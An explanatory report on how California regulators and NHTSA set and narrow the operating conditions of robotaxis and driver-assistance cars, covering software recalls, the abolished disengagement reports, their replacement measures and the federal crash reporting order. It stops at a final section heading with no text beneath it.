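# How field incidents change the conditions in which autonomous systems may operate

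## Who decides where an autonomous vehicle may drive

An autonomous vehicle is a car or truck that a computer can drive without help from a person. Its maker designs it for only certain places, roads, speeds, weather and times of day, and in some states a regulator must approve those conditions before the vehicle may carry the public. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. A company or a regulator may narrow the ODD after a crash, a run of traffic violations or some other incident, and a company that wants more business will eventually try to widen it.

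### One robotaxi's conditions

In June 2022 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, became the first company in California allowed to charge the public for rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger carriers, granted the permission. Its announcement and its decision, *Resolution TL-19137* (2022), give the conditions. The table compares them with the conditions for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from a list that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles published less than three years later (California DMV, 2025).

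| Condition | Cruise, June 2022 | Waymo, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Part of San Francisco, without the dense downtown core | All or part of nearly 60 cities and towns around San Francisco and Los Angeles |
| Road type | Selected surface streets; no active rail crossings, no lanes with light rail | No limit listed |
| Speed | Up to 30 mph | All speeds |
| Weather | No heavy rain, fog or smoke; no hail, sleet or snow | All rain, fog and other conditions |
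| Hours | 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | All hours |
| Fleet size | Up to 30 cars | No limit listed |
| Human on board | None | None |

Fleet size and the presence of a safety driver are not strictly part of the operational design domain (ODD), since neither describes the road or the weather. Regulators adjust them for the same purpose, though, and can do so after an incident.

Regulators set operating conditions for each company's system rather than for a whole city. In February 2022, when Waymo and Cruise still had safety drivers aboard, the California Public Utilities Commission let Waymo carry passengers in parts of San Francisco at any hour and at up to 65 mph, while Cruise could do so only at night and at up to 30 mph (CPUC, 2022). When the Commission later let Cruise operate without a safety driver, it wrote in the resolution that driverless passenger service had been too limited so far to quantify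 the risks against the benefits. It judged Cruise's safety plan appropriate for a small overnight service outside downtown, and required a new plan for any change of hours, area, road type, speed or weather.

### Automated driving and driver assistance

An operational design domain (ODD) matters most when no person is watching the road. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (automation everywhere, at all times). Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS), which perform the complete driving task. At Level 3 a person still sits in the driver's seat, ready to take over when the system alerts them, but Cruise's and Waymo's driverless cars had no such person.

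Level 2 is driver assistance. The system steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise at all times, according to the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety. As Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out, the levels describe features, not whole vehicles, so one car may have a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighborhood in good weather.

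With Level 2, the driver has to notice when the car has left its ODD. An ADS has to detect this itself, so California requires the manufacturer to certify that the car cannot drive autonomously outside its ODD, and to describe how the car reacts if it ends up there anyway. For example, it might pull out of the traffic lanes or call on a remote driver.

### Company, state and federal agency

The company operating the vehicles can act fastest. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo barred its fleet from driving in more places and at more times, wherever it saw a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. It did this through weather controls and changes to the cars' maps, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which reproduces Waymo's own account.

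A company also chooses how much of its permission to use, so the conditions in which its cars drive on a given night may be much narrower than its permit allows. In November 2025 the DMV opened the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California to Waymo, but CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* noted that the company had announced no timeline for going there. A year later Waymo had let its cars onto freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas, Aguilar Prieto reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

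Raising the ceiling takes longer. California gives out permission in steps: testing with a driver, testing without one, and then deployment, meaning operation outside a testing program. Under rules that took effect in April 2026, the maker of an ordinary-sized driverless car must log 50,000 autonomous miles with a test driver before it may test without one, and 50,000 driverless miles across the intended ODD before it may deploy. Once it has a deployment permit, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires an amended application before the company

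- adds an area, a road type or a vehicle model,
- raises the top speed by more than 15 mph,
- drops a weather exclusion or other listed restriction, or
- changes its days or hours.

The application must be supported by at least 25,000 test miles in the intended ODD and an updated safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in stated conditions. The DMV must then conclude that the system poses no unreasonable risk of accident or injury. Nearly all the listed changes widen the ODD. A company can give up a road or a neighborhood without asking anyone, though read literally, the rule would require an application even to shorten operating hours. The speed clause, as worded, would let a car with a 30 mph permit go to 45 mph without a new application.

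Paid passenger service needs approval from both the DMV and the CPUC. The CPUC took almost seven months to approve Cruise's driverless permit, from the application on November 5, 2021 to approval on June 2, 2022, while Waymo's flood restrictions took less than a day.

Cities have little say in where autonomous vehicles may drive. San Francisco's transport agencies told the Commission that Cruise's cars were stopping in traffic lanes to pick people up, and urged it to investigate before deciding. Cruise answered that the technical abilities of its cars were a matter for the DMV, and the Commission granted the permit. Cities do get written notice of the ODD, the roads and the hours. Since July 2026, California's emergency officials have also been able to mark off an area by electronic message, and the company must then direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes.

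The California DMV can also suspend or revoke a permit, and since April 2026 it can restrict one. It used this newer power in November 2026 to bar Waymo from the state's freeways. The order applied only in California, but Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) that Waymo chose to halt freeway driving in its other markets. Other states write their own rules, and the Texas DMV's date from February 2026.

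NHTSA does not issue operating permits. Its safety standards cover how manufacturers build vehicles, including brake pedals and mirrors, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. The closest thing to federal permission is an exemption for a vehicle that lacks a required part. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox obtained one in the summer of 2026. That September, Karl Bode reported in Techdirt that NHTSA was investigating Tesla for putting its Cybercab on the road in Austin without going through the exemption process.

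Federal standards do not yet specify how an autonomous car must behave in traffic. NHTSA began work on such requirements in 2026, and its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish them within the current presidential term, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). For now, the agency mostly acts after problems arise, by collecting crash reports from companies, investigating possible defects and overseeing recalls.

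### What a software recall is

A robotaxi recall is mainly a legal filing in which the manufacturer tells NHTSA that its product has a safety defect and explains how it will fix it.

NHTSA explained how it applies this system to driving software in a September 2016 enforcement bulletin that explicitly covers fully self-driving vehicles. A software defect exists when "the engineering or root cause of the hazard is known", regardless of the number of injuries (quoted in the blog Chemical Facility Security News, 2016). NHTSA (2016) also told manufacturers to contact the agency promptly when they discover a safety risk in a vehicle already in use, and warned that it would use its enforcement powers if they failed to deal with the risk. The bulletin is non-binding guidance.

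Once the manufacturer or the agency determines that a defect affects safety, the manufacturer has five working days to report it, under NHTSA's *49 C.F.R. PART 573*. The basic facts go in first, and whatever is missing can follow. Waymo's flood report of May 2026 is typical of what such a filing contains:

- the product and the number affected: 3,791 driving systems, all of them presumed defective;
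- the defect: on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane;
- the risk: loss of control;
- a chronology, here with a single triggering event and an empty car;
- the remedy, and the schedule for telling owners and dealers.

Knowing the root cause may be enough to establish a defect, but a company can evidently recall its software without stating the cause, since Waymo left the space for it blank.

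Waymo imposed its new restrictions on the whole fleet on April 20, before its safety board decided on a recall on April 24, so none of the 3,791 systems had to leave the road. In effect, Waymo recalled its driving system as it stood before April 20. By May 6, the date of the report, every affected car was already driving under the interim remedy, and the final remedy was still in development. Waymo owned all the cars, so it had no other owners to notify.

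An earlier case shows that a recall may do little to settle whether a company's cars may drive. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a center divider and a traffic sign in California. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, traces the crash to a tiny rounding discrepancy that a diagnostic check could mistake for an error in the car's location. The driving system shut itself off, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code, and NHTSA accepted the fix and saw no need to take the three affected vehicles off the road permanently. The DMV had meanwhile withdrawn the company's permit. When it restored the permit in late 2022, it required Pony.ai to put a safety driver back in the car.

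California has since linked the two systems. A manufacturer must send the DMV a copy of its defect report on the day it files with NHTSA, and the DMV can decide to immediately suspend vehicles whose driving system is under an open recall.

### From incident to changed conditions

An incident leads to a change in the ODD only after several steps, and the process can fail at any of them. First, someone has to detect the incident. NHTSA notes that an ADS usually records a crash in detail and transmits the data, whereas the maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it. Events short of a crash are even easier to miss. Before the 2026 rules, the DMV learned of robotaxis stuck in traffic lanes only from social media and the news, according to the Assembly briefing. The incident must then be reported to whoever has the power to act, and someone must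 determine whether the cause was a coding error, a gap in what the system can recognize, or a situation nobody planned for.

The response to an incident can be a software remedy or an operating restriction. A software remedy, such as Pony.ai's corrected check, changes how the car behaves but not the conditions in which it may drive. An operating restriction narrows those conditions, the hours or the fleet. Waymo's flood measure was a restriction, even though the recall report calls it an "interim remedy". It made the car less likely to encounter deep water, but if the weather controls missed a flood, nothing in the measure itself would make the car stop.

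A little arithmetic makes the difference plain:

expected incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure

Exposure is the number of miles, trips or encounters in which the incident could have happened. A software remedy is meant to lower the rate of incidents per unit of exposure, while a restriction is meant to lower the exposure itself. Either will reduce the number of incidents, so a drop in that number is not enough to conclude that the car drives better.

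Raw counts mislead in other ways too. The Assembly briefing lists 1,352 reported autonomous-vehicle crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, but the differences mostly reflect where the companies operate. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive, and it warns that it has not adjusted its crash counts for either. For flooded roads, the useful rate is incidents per encounter with a flooded road, since miles driven on dry roads include no such encounters.

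Restrictions are awkward to lift because, while the cars stay away from floods, a record of no flood incidents doesn't show whether the software has improved. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a test track, simulation or drives with a human aboard. In California, the company submits data on how it has addressed the deficiencies that led to the restriction, and the DMV lifts it once satisfied. The rules require at least 25,000 test miles to widen an ODD but set no mileage or incident rate for lifting a restriction, so the department judges how much proof is enough.

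## California's disengagement reports and why they were abolished

For more than a decade, the best-known statistic about self-driving cars in California was how far they drove before a human took over. Companies testing in the state had to report these takeovers, called disengagements, and the California DMV published the figures every year. In April 2026 the DMV replaced the reports with several new measures.

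### What companies had to report

A 2012 state law let companies test autonomous vehicles on public roads, and the DMV's first testing rules, issued in 2014, required an annual report on disengagements. The California State Assembly briefing defines a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately.

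Each report covered December 1 to November 30 and gave the miles driven and the place and circumstances of each disengagement, according to the trade publication CollisionWeek. Companies left out testing on test tracks, in simulation and in other states, along with testing of any system below Level 3. Tesla held a testing permit but reported no testing for 2020 because its "Full Self-Driving" was a Level 2 system (Crowe, 2021, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*).

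The largest gap was commercial service, because a company did not have to report disengagements in cars it ran under a deployment permit. The findings in *CA AB3061*, a bill from the California Legislature's 2023–24 session, suggest that the DMV mainly had privately owned cars in mind when it wrote its 2018 deployment rules. An ordinary owner is not a trained test driver and keeps no log for the manufacturer, so the exemption probably looked sensible. The industry then turned to robotaxis, which the companies own and monitor.

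By the Assembly's count, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between the start of 2023 and September 2025. Waymo's last annual disengagement report covered about 3.3 million miles.

### Nuro's 646 miles

The last reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in that time, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The campaign group Consumer Watchdog picked out three companies in its *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. The last column of the table is miles divided by disengagements.

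| Company and reporting year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |

Nuro's disengagements per mile roughly tripled in a year, to an average of one every 646 miles. Consumer Watchdog concluded that Nuro's cars could not go 700 miles without human intervention, and called it frightening that Uber planned to use them for robotaxis. But the 646-mile figure is an average, so some stretches between disengagements must have been longer.

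The change is too large to attribute to chance, but it doesn't show that Nuro's system got worse, because the result also depends on where the cars drove. In an invented example, a system disengages once every 5,000 miles on quiet suburban roads and once every 500 miles downtown. If 16% of its test miles are downtown, it averages 2,049 miles per disengagement. If the downtown share rises to 75%, the average falls to 645, almost exactly Nuro's drop, with no change in the software. Nuro may not have changed its routes like this, but we can't rule it out from the headline figure alone.

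Disengagement counts also depend on how companies instruct their test drivers. A company that tells drivers to take over at the first doubt will record more disengagements than one that lets the car try to resolve the problem itself, so the more cautious company looks worse even though its testing may well be safer.

Companies also had to judge whether safety had required a takeover. In 2020, Toyota reported 1,215 disengagements in 2,875 miles, or one every 2.4 miles, while Waymo reported one every 29,945 miles. Different test programs and ways of counting must explain much of the gap, since Waymo's system is unlikely to have been 12,000 times better.

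Waymo's record is perhaps the clearest example of how the disengagement figures can mislead. Its average fell from 29,945 miles per disengagement in 2020 to 19,234 in the last report, which, taken at face value, means its system got worse. Over the same years, Waymo built a driverless service that was giving more than a million rides a month in California. A likely explanation is that Waymo had moved its most proven operations to the deployment permit, leaving newer vehicles, software and roads in the test figures.

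### The 2020 ranking and what followed

Waymo and Cruise averaged almost the same distance per disengagement in 2020. Waymo had 21 disengagements in 628,839 miles, an average of 29,945 miles, and Cruise had 27 in 770,049 miles, an average of 28,520. Two more disengagements would have put Waymo behind Cruise. The Chinese company AutoX came third with an average of 20,367 miles, based on only two disengagements. One more would have reduced its average to 13,578 miles.

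The two leaders, Waymo and Cruise, had each more than doubled their average miles between disengagements in a year, and Cruise announced that it had gone the final three months without a reportable disengagement. Three years later, Cruise lost its driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and it never got them back. Waymo went on to run the state's largest robotaxi service.

Cruise ranked second and Pony.ai fourth of the 29 companies that reported test driving in 2020. In 2021, a Pony.ai test car crashed after its driving system shut itself off. The Assembly briefing names only these two companies as having faced DMV action over safety by June 2026.

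Companies near the top of the ranking were generally more ready to take the driver out, and a car without a driver has nobody aboard to prevent a crash. A good ranking does not in itself make trouble more likely, but it was no warning of trouble either, because a count of disengagements does not measure severity. Pony.ai's shutdown just before its crash would count once, and so would a test driver taking over a little early at a busy junction.

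There is no sign that the DMV ever granted or withdrew a permit because of a disengagement rate. It did enforce the requirement to file reports. Crowe reports that the DMV suspended Kaizr's permit after the company tested on public roads and then submitted no report.

### How the DMV changed its mind

The DMV's draft rules of April 2025 would have kept disengagement reports and also required companies to submit a year of disengagement data when they applied to change a driverless testing permit, for example to add new roads. The industry objected, and by February 2026 the department had dropped the idea.

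California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules says the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The department accepted the companies' argument that test drivers often switch off the system for routine or discretionary reasons, and that these disengagements provide little evidence about whether it failed.

The California DMV describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine ones, but the rule's definition covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. Either companies had been reporting more than they needed to, or the department was describing its own rule too broadly. A clearer definition might have fixed some of the problems, though not the differences in routes and test programs.

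The industry had an obvious interest in ending an embarrassing ranking of companies by disengagement rate, but Waymo was already criticizing the ranking in 2020, when it was in first place. It said that its tests covered different vehicles, software and environments, so the rate could not predict how its cars would perform in real service. Cruise made similar criticisms while advertising its own results.

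The best argument for keeping the reports was that they were public. Crowe acknowledged that companies supplied the numbers themselves, but considered them the best information available without a standard test. Anyone could see how much a company was testing and, from the 2020 reports onward, whether the driver or the system had started each disengagement. A jump like Nuro's is a good reason to ask a company what changed, even if readers can't tell from the number alone.

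Consumer Watchdog quotes research by the think tank RAND, which found that proving a system's safety in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes billions. No company can drive that far before its first deployment. Regulators therefore need to track something more frequent than serious crashes, but it is hard to find an event that companies count the same way and that is clearly linked to danger.

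### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars were supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the company said in a statement that the scale of the outage had kept some of them stationary for longer than usual (Fortune, 2025). It later told city supervisors that a surge in requests to its remote assistants had slowed their responses, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a March 2026 hearing.

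Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They stalled for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions, an average of nearly twice per car. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with the CPUC, quotes these figures from Waymo.

According to the filing, firefighters sent to the burning substation had to move a Waymo to make room for other crews, and a stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m., but reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. because the suspension did not move cars that were already stuck.

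Dispatchers had also had trouble with the hotline during an earlier emergency, on June 8, 2025. They made five calls without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

Disengagement reports would have left out nearly all of this. Waymo was running a commercial service under its deployment permit and so was exempt. Even without the exemption, a car that waited at a dark junction for advice and then drove on would not have counted, because it never left autonomous mode. An annual average would also have hidden that hundreds of cars had the same problem within a few hours. As with flooded roads, the useful denominator would be the number of times cars encountered the hazard, in this case dark signals.

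The DMV was still relying on the news and social media, and the city had only partial information. SFMTA used emergency calls, complaints and staff reports to identify 42 separate incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six the Saturday before. Some of the 42 incidents involved several cars, but together they covered only a small fraction of the 1,593 stoppages in Waymo's data.

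Nearly three weeks after the blackout, Waymo had still not said how many of its cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It then gave the CPUC the totals publicly but claimed the details were confidential, so the city could not see where each car had stopped or for how long. At the March hearing, the company apologized but declined to tell supervisors how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

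Waymo imposed the one-day suspension itself. Its longer-term response was more training for hotline staff and a software update to help the cars interpret signals during a blackout. The DMV took no action on Waymo's permit, which it did not yet have the power to restrict.

### What replaced the reports

The new rules, which the DMV adopted on April 28, 2026, replace the single count with several narrower ones. Some of these also apply to commercial service.

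| Report | What has to happen | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction or degraded performance keeps the system from driving reliably, and the human takes over | Tests with a driver; Level 3 deployment |
| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and someone has to retrieve or drive it | Driverless tests and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 meters per second, braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or more | All tests, but no deployment |
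| Miles traveled | The car drives autonomously on public roads | All tests and deployment |
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer sees an alleged traffic violation | All tests and deployment |

Companies must also send the DMV their crash reports in the federal format, whatever permit they hold.

The system-failure report is the closest successor to the old one. It leaves out precautionary takeovers, but it may also leave out some made in dangerous situations. For example, a test driver might grab the wheel because the software, while running normally, starts to turn into a cyclist's path. Under the old definition, this was clearly a disengagement because safety required it. It is less clear whether it now counts as a "malfunction or degradation", and the company makes the first judgment.

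Immobilization reports directly address stalled robotaxis. California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* requires companies to report how long each car was stuck, what they did to move it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks. Companies must also report whether several of their cars were blocking a lane within 50 meters of one another, which is useful in a citywide failure.

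But the definition is narrow, and a car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then resumed its trip could be left out of the new figures. In the San Francisco outage, 96% of the 1,593 stoppages ended when the car drove on, so only about 64 would clearly qualify. The transportation authority's account similarly lists at least 63 manual retrievals.

Hard braking matters because a driver behind may hit the car. A study in *Accident Analysis & Prevention*, cited in the Assembly briefing, found that 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. The threshold is fairly demanding. Braking at 5 m/s² for half a second slows the car by only 2.5 m/s, so it must brake harder or longer to slow by the required 3 m/s (about 7 mph).

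The California DMV raised the threshold for reporting hard braking after companies commented on its draft, to avoid collecting reports of sensible stops that might look alarming. As a result, companies do not have to report hard braking on a 25 mph city street. They also do not have to report any braking by commercial robotaxis, which leaves part of the old deployment exemption in place. The DMV also dropped a requirement that companies explain the causes of each event and what they did about them.

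Miles traveled may be the most useful addition, because the DMV will now be able to calculate rates for commercial service, such as immobilizations per million miles.

When a driverless car runs a red light, there is no driver to ticket, so an officer can issue a notice of noncompliance instead. The officer can leave the notice in the car with its registration papers, hand it to a company representative at the scene, or mail it. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked it urgent because the car's driving appeared dangerous.

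The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) warns that a company can lose its permit if it fails to forward a notice on time. This matters because police do not have to send the DMV a copy. A notice carries no set fine or penalty points. A DMV spokesperson told the Miami Herald that the department would review each incident, investigate if necessary and decide what the manufacturer had to fix.

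Crash reporting in the federal format began on April 28, 2026, and police could issue notices from July 1. Monthly reports on testing began on August 26, after the DMV gave companies 120 days to set up their systems. The first quarterly reports on deployed vehicles were due by September 30, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), and the next are due on December 31.

As of early December 2026, the DMV does not appear to have published any figures from the monthly or quarterly reports. San Francisco has a strong interest in how much the DMV will release. In February, the city asked the CPUC to reject companies' claims that the number, length and location of stoppages on public roads are confidential.

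## The federal crash reporting order

Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO) has required carmakers and robotaxi companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS) or Level 2 driver assistance. California now takes its own crash reports in the format NHTSA designed for the order.

Before the order, NHTSA heard about crashes involving cars with automation haphazardly, through news stories, the police or companies that chose to get in touch. Manufacturers were already sending it "early warning" reports about deaths and injuries, but these came quarterly, covered only cases in which someone had made a claim or alleged a defect, and did not identify cars with automation, according to *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA's 2026 justification for the order. Federal agencies need approval from the White House's Office of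 Management and Budget (OMB) to collect this kind of information. NHTSA applied for emergency approval on June 29, 2021, and received it the next day, according to its *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2021).

### What triggers a report

The order binds only the companies it names. There are 106 of them, including carmakers, parts suppliers, software developers and fleet operators. Drivers and private owners do not have to report anything. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, a company must report a crash if it meets all of these conditions:

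1. A vehicle physically hit another road user or some property, and this caused, or allegedly caused, damage, injury or death.
2. The company's vehicle was part of the impact or allegedly contributed to it, for example by braking so hard that two cars behind it collided.
3. The crash happened on a publicly accessible road in the United States.
4. The ADS or Level 2 system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts.
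5. The company has notice of the crash. Notice can come from the car's own data, a customer, a news story or a lawsuit, and the company need not have verified it.
6. The crash was serious enough.

The last condition also sets the deadline. A company has five calendar days to report a crash if someone died or went to the hospital, if an airbag deployed, or if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or anyone else outside a car or truck. This applies to both ADS and Level 2 systems, regardless of whose airbag deployed or which vehicle the injured person was in. For ADS, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needed towing.

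Companies must report less serious crashes only if they involve an ADS. The company must report such a crash by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. It must also report crashes with less damage if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or an object. For example, it must report a crash in which its robotaxi scrapes a gate, but not one in which another driver lightly bumps the robotaxi at a red light.

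The 30-second rule is deliberately broad. If a driver takes back control ten seconds before hitting a tree, the system was not driving at impact, but it may have handed over too late or left the driver unsure who was in charge. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA replied to public comments on the order and gave this reason for keeping the rule. The drawback is that the data also include crashes that had little to do with the automation.

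A late, incomplete or false report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### How NHTSA loosened the order

The table compares the three main versions, leaving out a minor amendment of August 2021.

| Crash or duty | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | One day | One day | Five days |
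| Airbag deployment only | One day | Five days | Five days |
| Towed vehicle only | One day | Five days | Five days for ADS; no report for Level 2 |
| Other ADS crashes | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, without the most minor ones |
| A month with no crashes | Company confirms this | Company confirms this | No report |

The 2025 version took effect on June 16. NHTSA announced it as part of a new policy on automated vehicles, whose aims include removing "unnecessary regulatory barriers". In the supporting statement, NHTSA explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's own follow-up "often did not occur for several days". Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash, before filing the form.

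This is a good argument against a one-day deadline, though it reflects the agency's capacity as well as the value of speed. NHTSA expects to receive 9,574 reports and updates a year, and to spend 15 minutes each on three-quarters of them and two hours each on the rest. That comes to about 6,600 hours a year, or roughly the work of three full-time analysts.

NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most minor ADS crashes because such crashes had seldom led to follow-up. It also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, since the duplicates sometimes confused its staff. The agency estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, down from 31,319. It says companies must still report most of the crashes they had to report before.

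The change to the rule on towed vehicles may matter more than the four extra days. If a Level 2 car leaves the road and has to be towed, the company no longer has to report the crash unless it meets another criterion. NHTSA already has trouble learning about Level 2 crashes, and this change removes one way for it to find out about them.

### What the crash counts can show

From mid-June to the end of 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving ADS and 787 involving Level 2 systems, according to NHTSA's July 2026 notice, *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance*. Level 2 systems are in millions of private cars, and their makers report only the more serious crashes, so the totals don't show which technology is safer.

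Comparing totals over time is also difficult. In an NHTSA analysis, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) counted 1,493 separate ADS crashes from July 2021 to June 2025, or about 31 a month. The average rose to about 80 a month in the second half of 2025, even though companies no longer had to report the smallest crashes. Robotaxi services grew enormously over these years, which could explain the whole increase, but the data don't include the mileage needed to check.

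The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), a research group funded by insurers, asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage reports by location. NHTSA refused, saying that the order is an early-warning system for defects and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. The agency can request mileage from a company once it is looking into a problem. That may be enough to find a faulty system, but it does not help a state or city decide whether a robotaxi service should be allowed to operate in a larger area. California's new mileage reports should provide some of the missing data, but only for that state.

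Even with mileage data, the records would need a lot of cleaning. For a study comparing Level 4 vehicles with human drivers, IIHS first removed 25% of the unique records because the incident was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there had been no crash. It then removed 78% of the remainder as less severe than the crashes people typically report to the police, which left about one in six of the original records. A company's raw total is therefore a poor measure of how often its cars have crashes that most people would worry about.

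### Missing crashes and missing details

A company can't report a crash it hasn't heard about, which is mainly a problem with privately owned Level 2 cars.

Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving BlueCruise, its hands-free Level 2 system, from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of another fatal crash, in Philadelphia, after a month, when federal investigators contacted the company. Consumer Reports (2026) takes both examples from a National Transportation Safety Board investigation. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed the data-collection program to transmit crash data.

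A carmaker with poor crash monitoring may therefore look safer than a competitor with good monitoring. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require any company that is technically able to monitor its vehicles to identify and report crashes. NHTSA kept the existing definition of notice and pointed out that it covers information from any source. This doesn't really answer the objection, because a company can still avoid learning about crashes. Companies with good data connections can still report late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla over reports it had filed months after the crashes.

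Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the automation feature, the written account of the crash, and whether the vehicle was inside its ODD. The ODD answer is especially important for deciding what to do next. After a crash inside the ODD, the company may need to improve the software or narrow the ODD, whereas after a crash outside it, the first problem is that the vehicle was operating there. NHTSA sees the answer, but the public may not. The agency also rejected a proposal for more detailed ODD categories, saying they would complicate the form unnecessarily.

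Redaction of the written accounts has drawn more criticism. Consumer Reports argues that companies should rarely, if ever, be able to hide the details of a crash on a public road. IIHS wants NHTSA to stop companies from redacting entire accounts and questions why some remove even road names, which other federal crash databases include. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes crashes in which federal filings listed Tesla's driver assistance as engaged, but redactions limited what the public could learn about them. NHTSA says the law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, though it continues to review what companies redact.

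The largest omission is dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. Under the order, a company doesn't have to report that its robotaxi ran a red light, passed a stopped school bus or entered a closed freeway lane unless there was an impact. The 1,593 Waymo stoppages during San Francisco's power outage would not have counted as crashes either. Some commenters asked NHTSA to require reports of near misses, but the agency declined because of the extra work for companies. It reserves the right to investigate incidents without a crash if it learns about them some other way.

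### The carmakers' case against the order

The most thorough objections to the order come from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most vehicles sold in the United States, along with suppliers and autonomous-vehicle developers. It wants NHTSA to stop requiring Level 2 reports altogether, since a human driver remains responsible for the car. It also wants the agency to

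- drop all ADS crashes with less than $1,000 of damage,
- shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, and
- allow five business days instead of five calendar days.

Level 2 systems that need the driver's hands on the wheel were available in roughly half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year. If the trend continues, the order will soon cover most new cars. The alliance argues, in part, that a duty that broad should go through a full rulemaking, with public notice and comment. This procedural point is fair, and NHTSA plans such a rule.

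The alliance also says that NHTSA underestimates the number of crash reports and therefore the work involved, but the pace of reporting in late 2025 suggests the estimates are too high. The agency expects 3,704 Level 2 crash reports and 5,425 ADS crash reports a year. At that pace, the annual totals would be only about 1,440 and 950. NHTSA says its Level 2 estimate matches the reports it has received, but this is hard to reconcile with its own total unless reporting rose sharply in 2026.

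The alliance is more convincing about the work of investigating crashes that companies never report. Manufacturers have to check every crash they hear about, and keep checking in case new information makes it reportable. From 2018 to 2022, the industry sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 injury, death and property-damage claims and notices a year under the early-warning rules, though many involved cars without driver assistance.

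Ending Level 2 reports would be a serious loss. NHTSA says they have informed numerous investigations. The alliance says the agency could rely on owners' complaints and early-warning reports instead, but the early-warning reports have the same gaps that led NHTSA to issue the order. The alliance also criticizes the Level 2 data for lacking mileage, but none of its recommended changes would add it.

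### From crash reports to investigations

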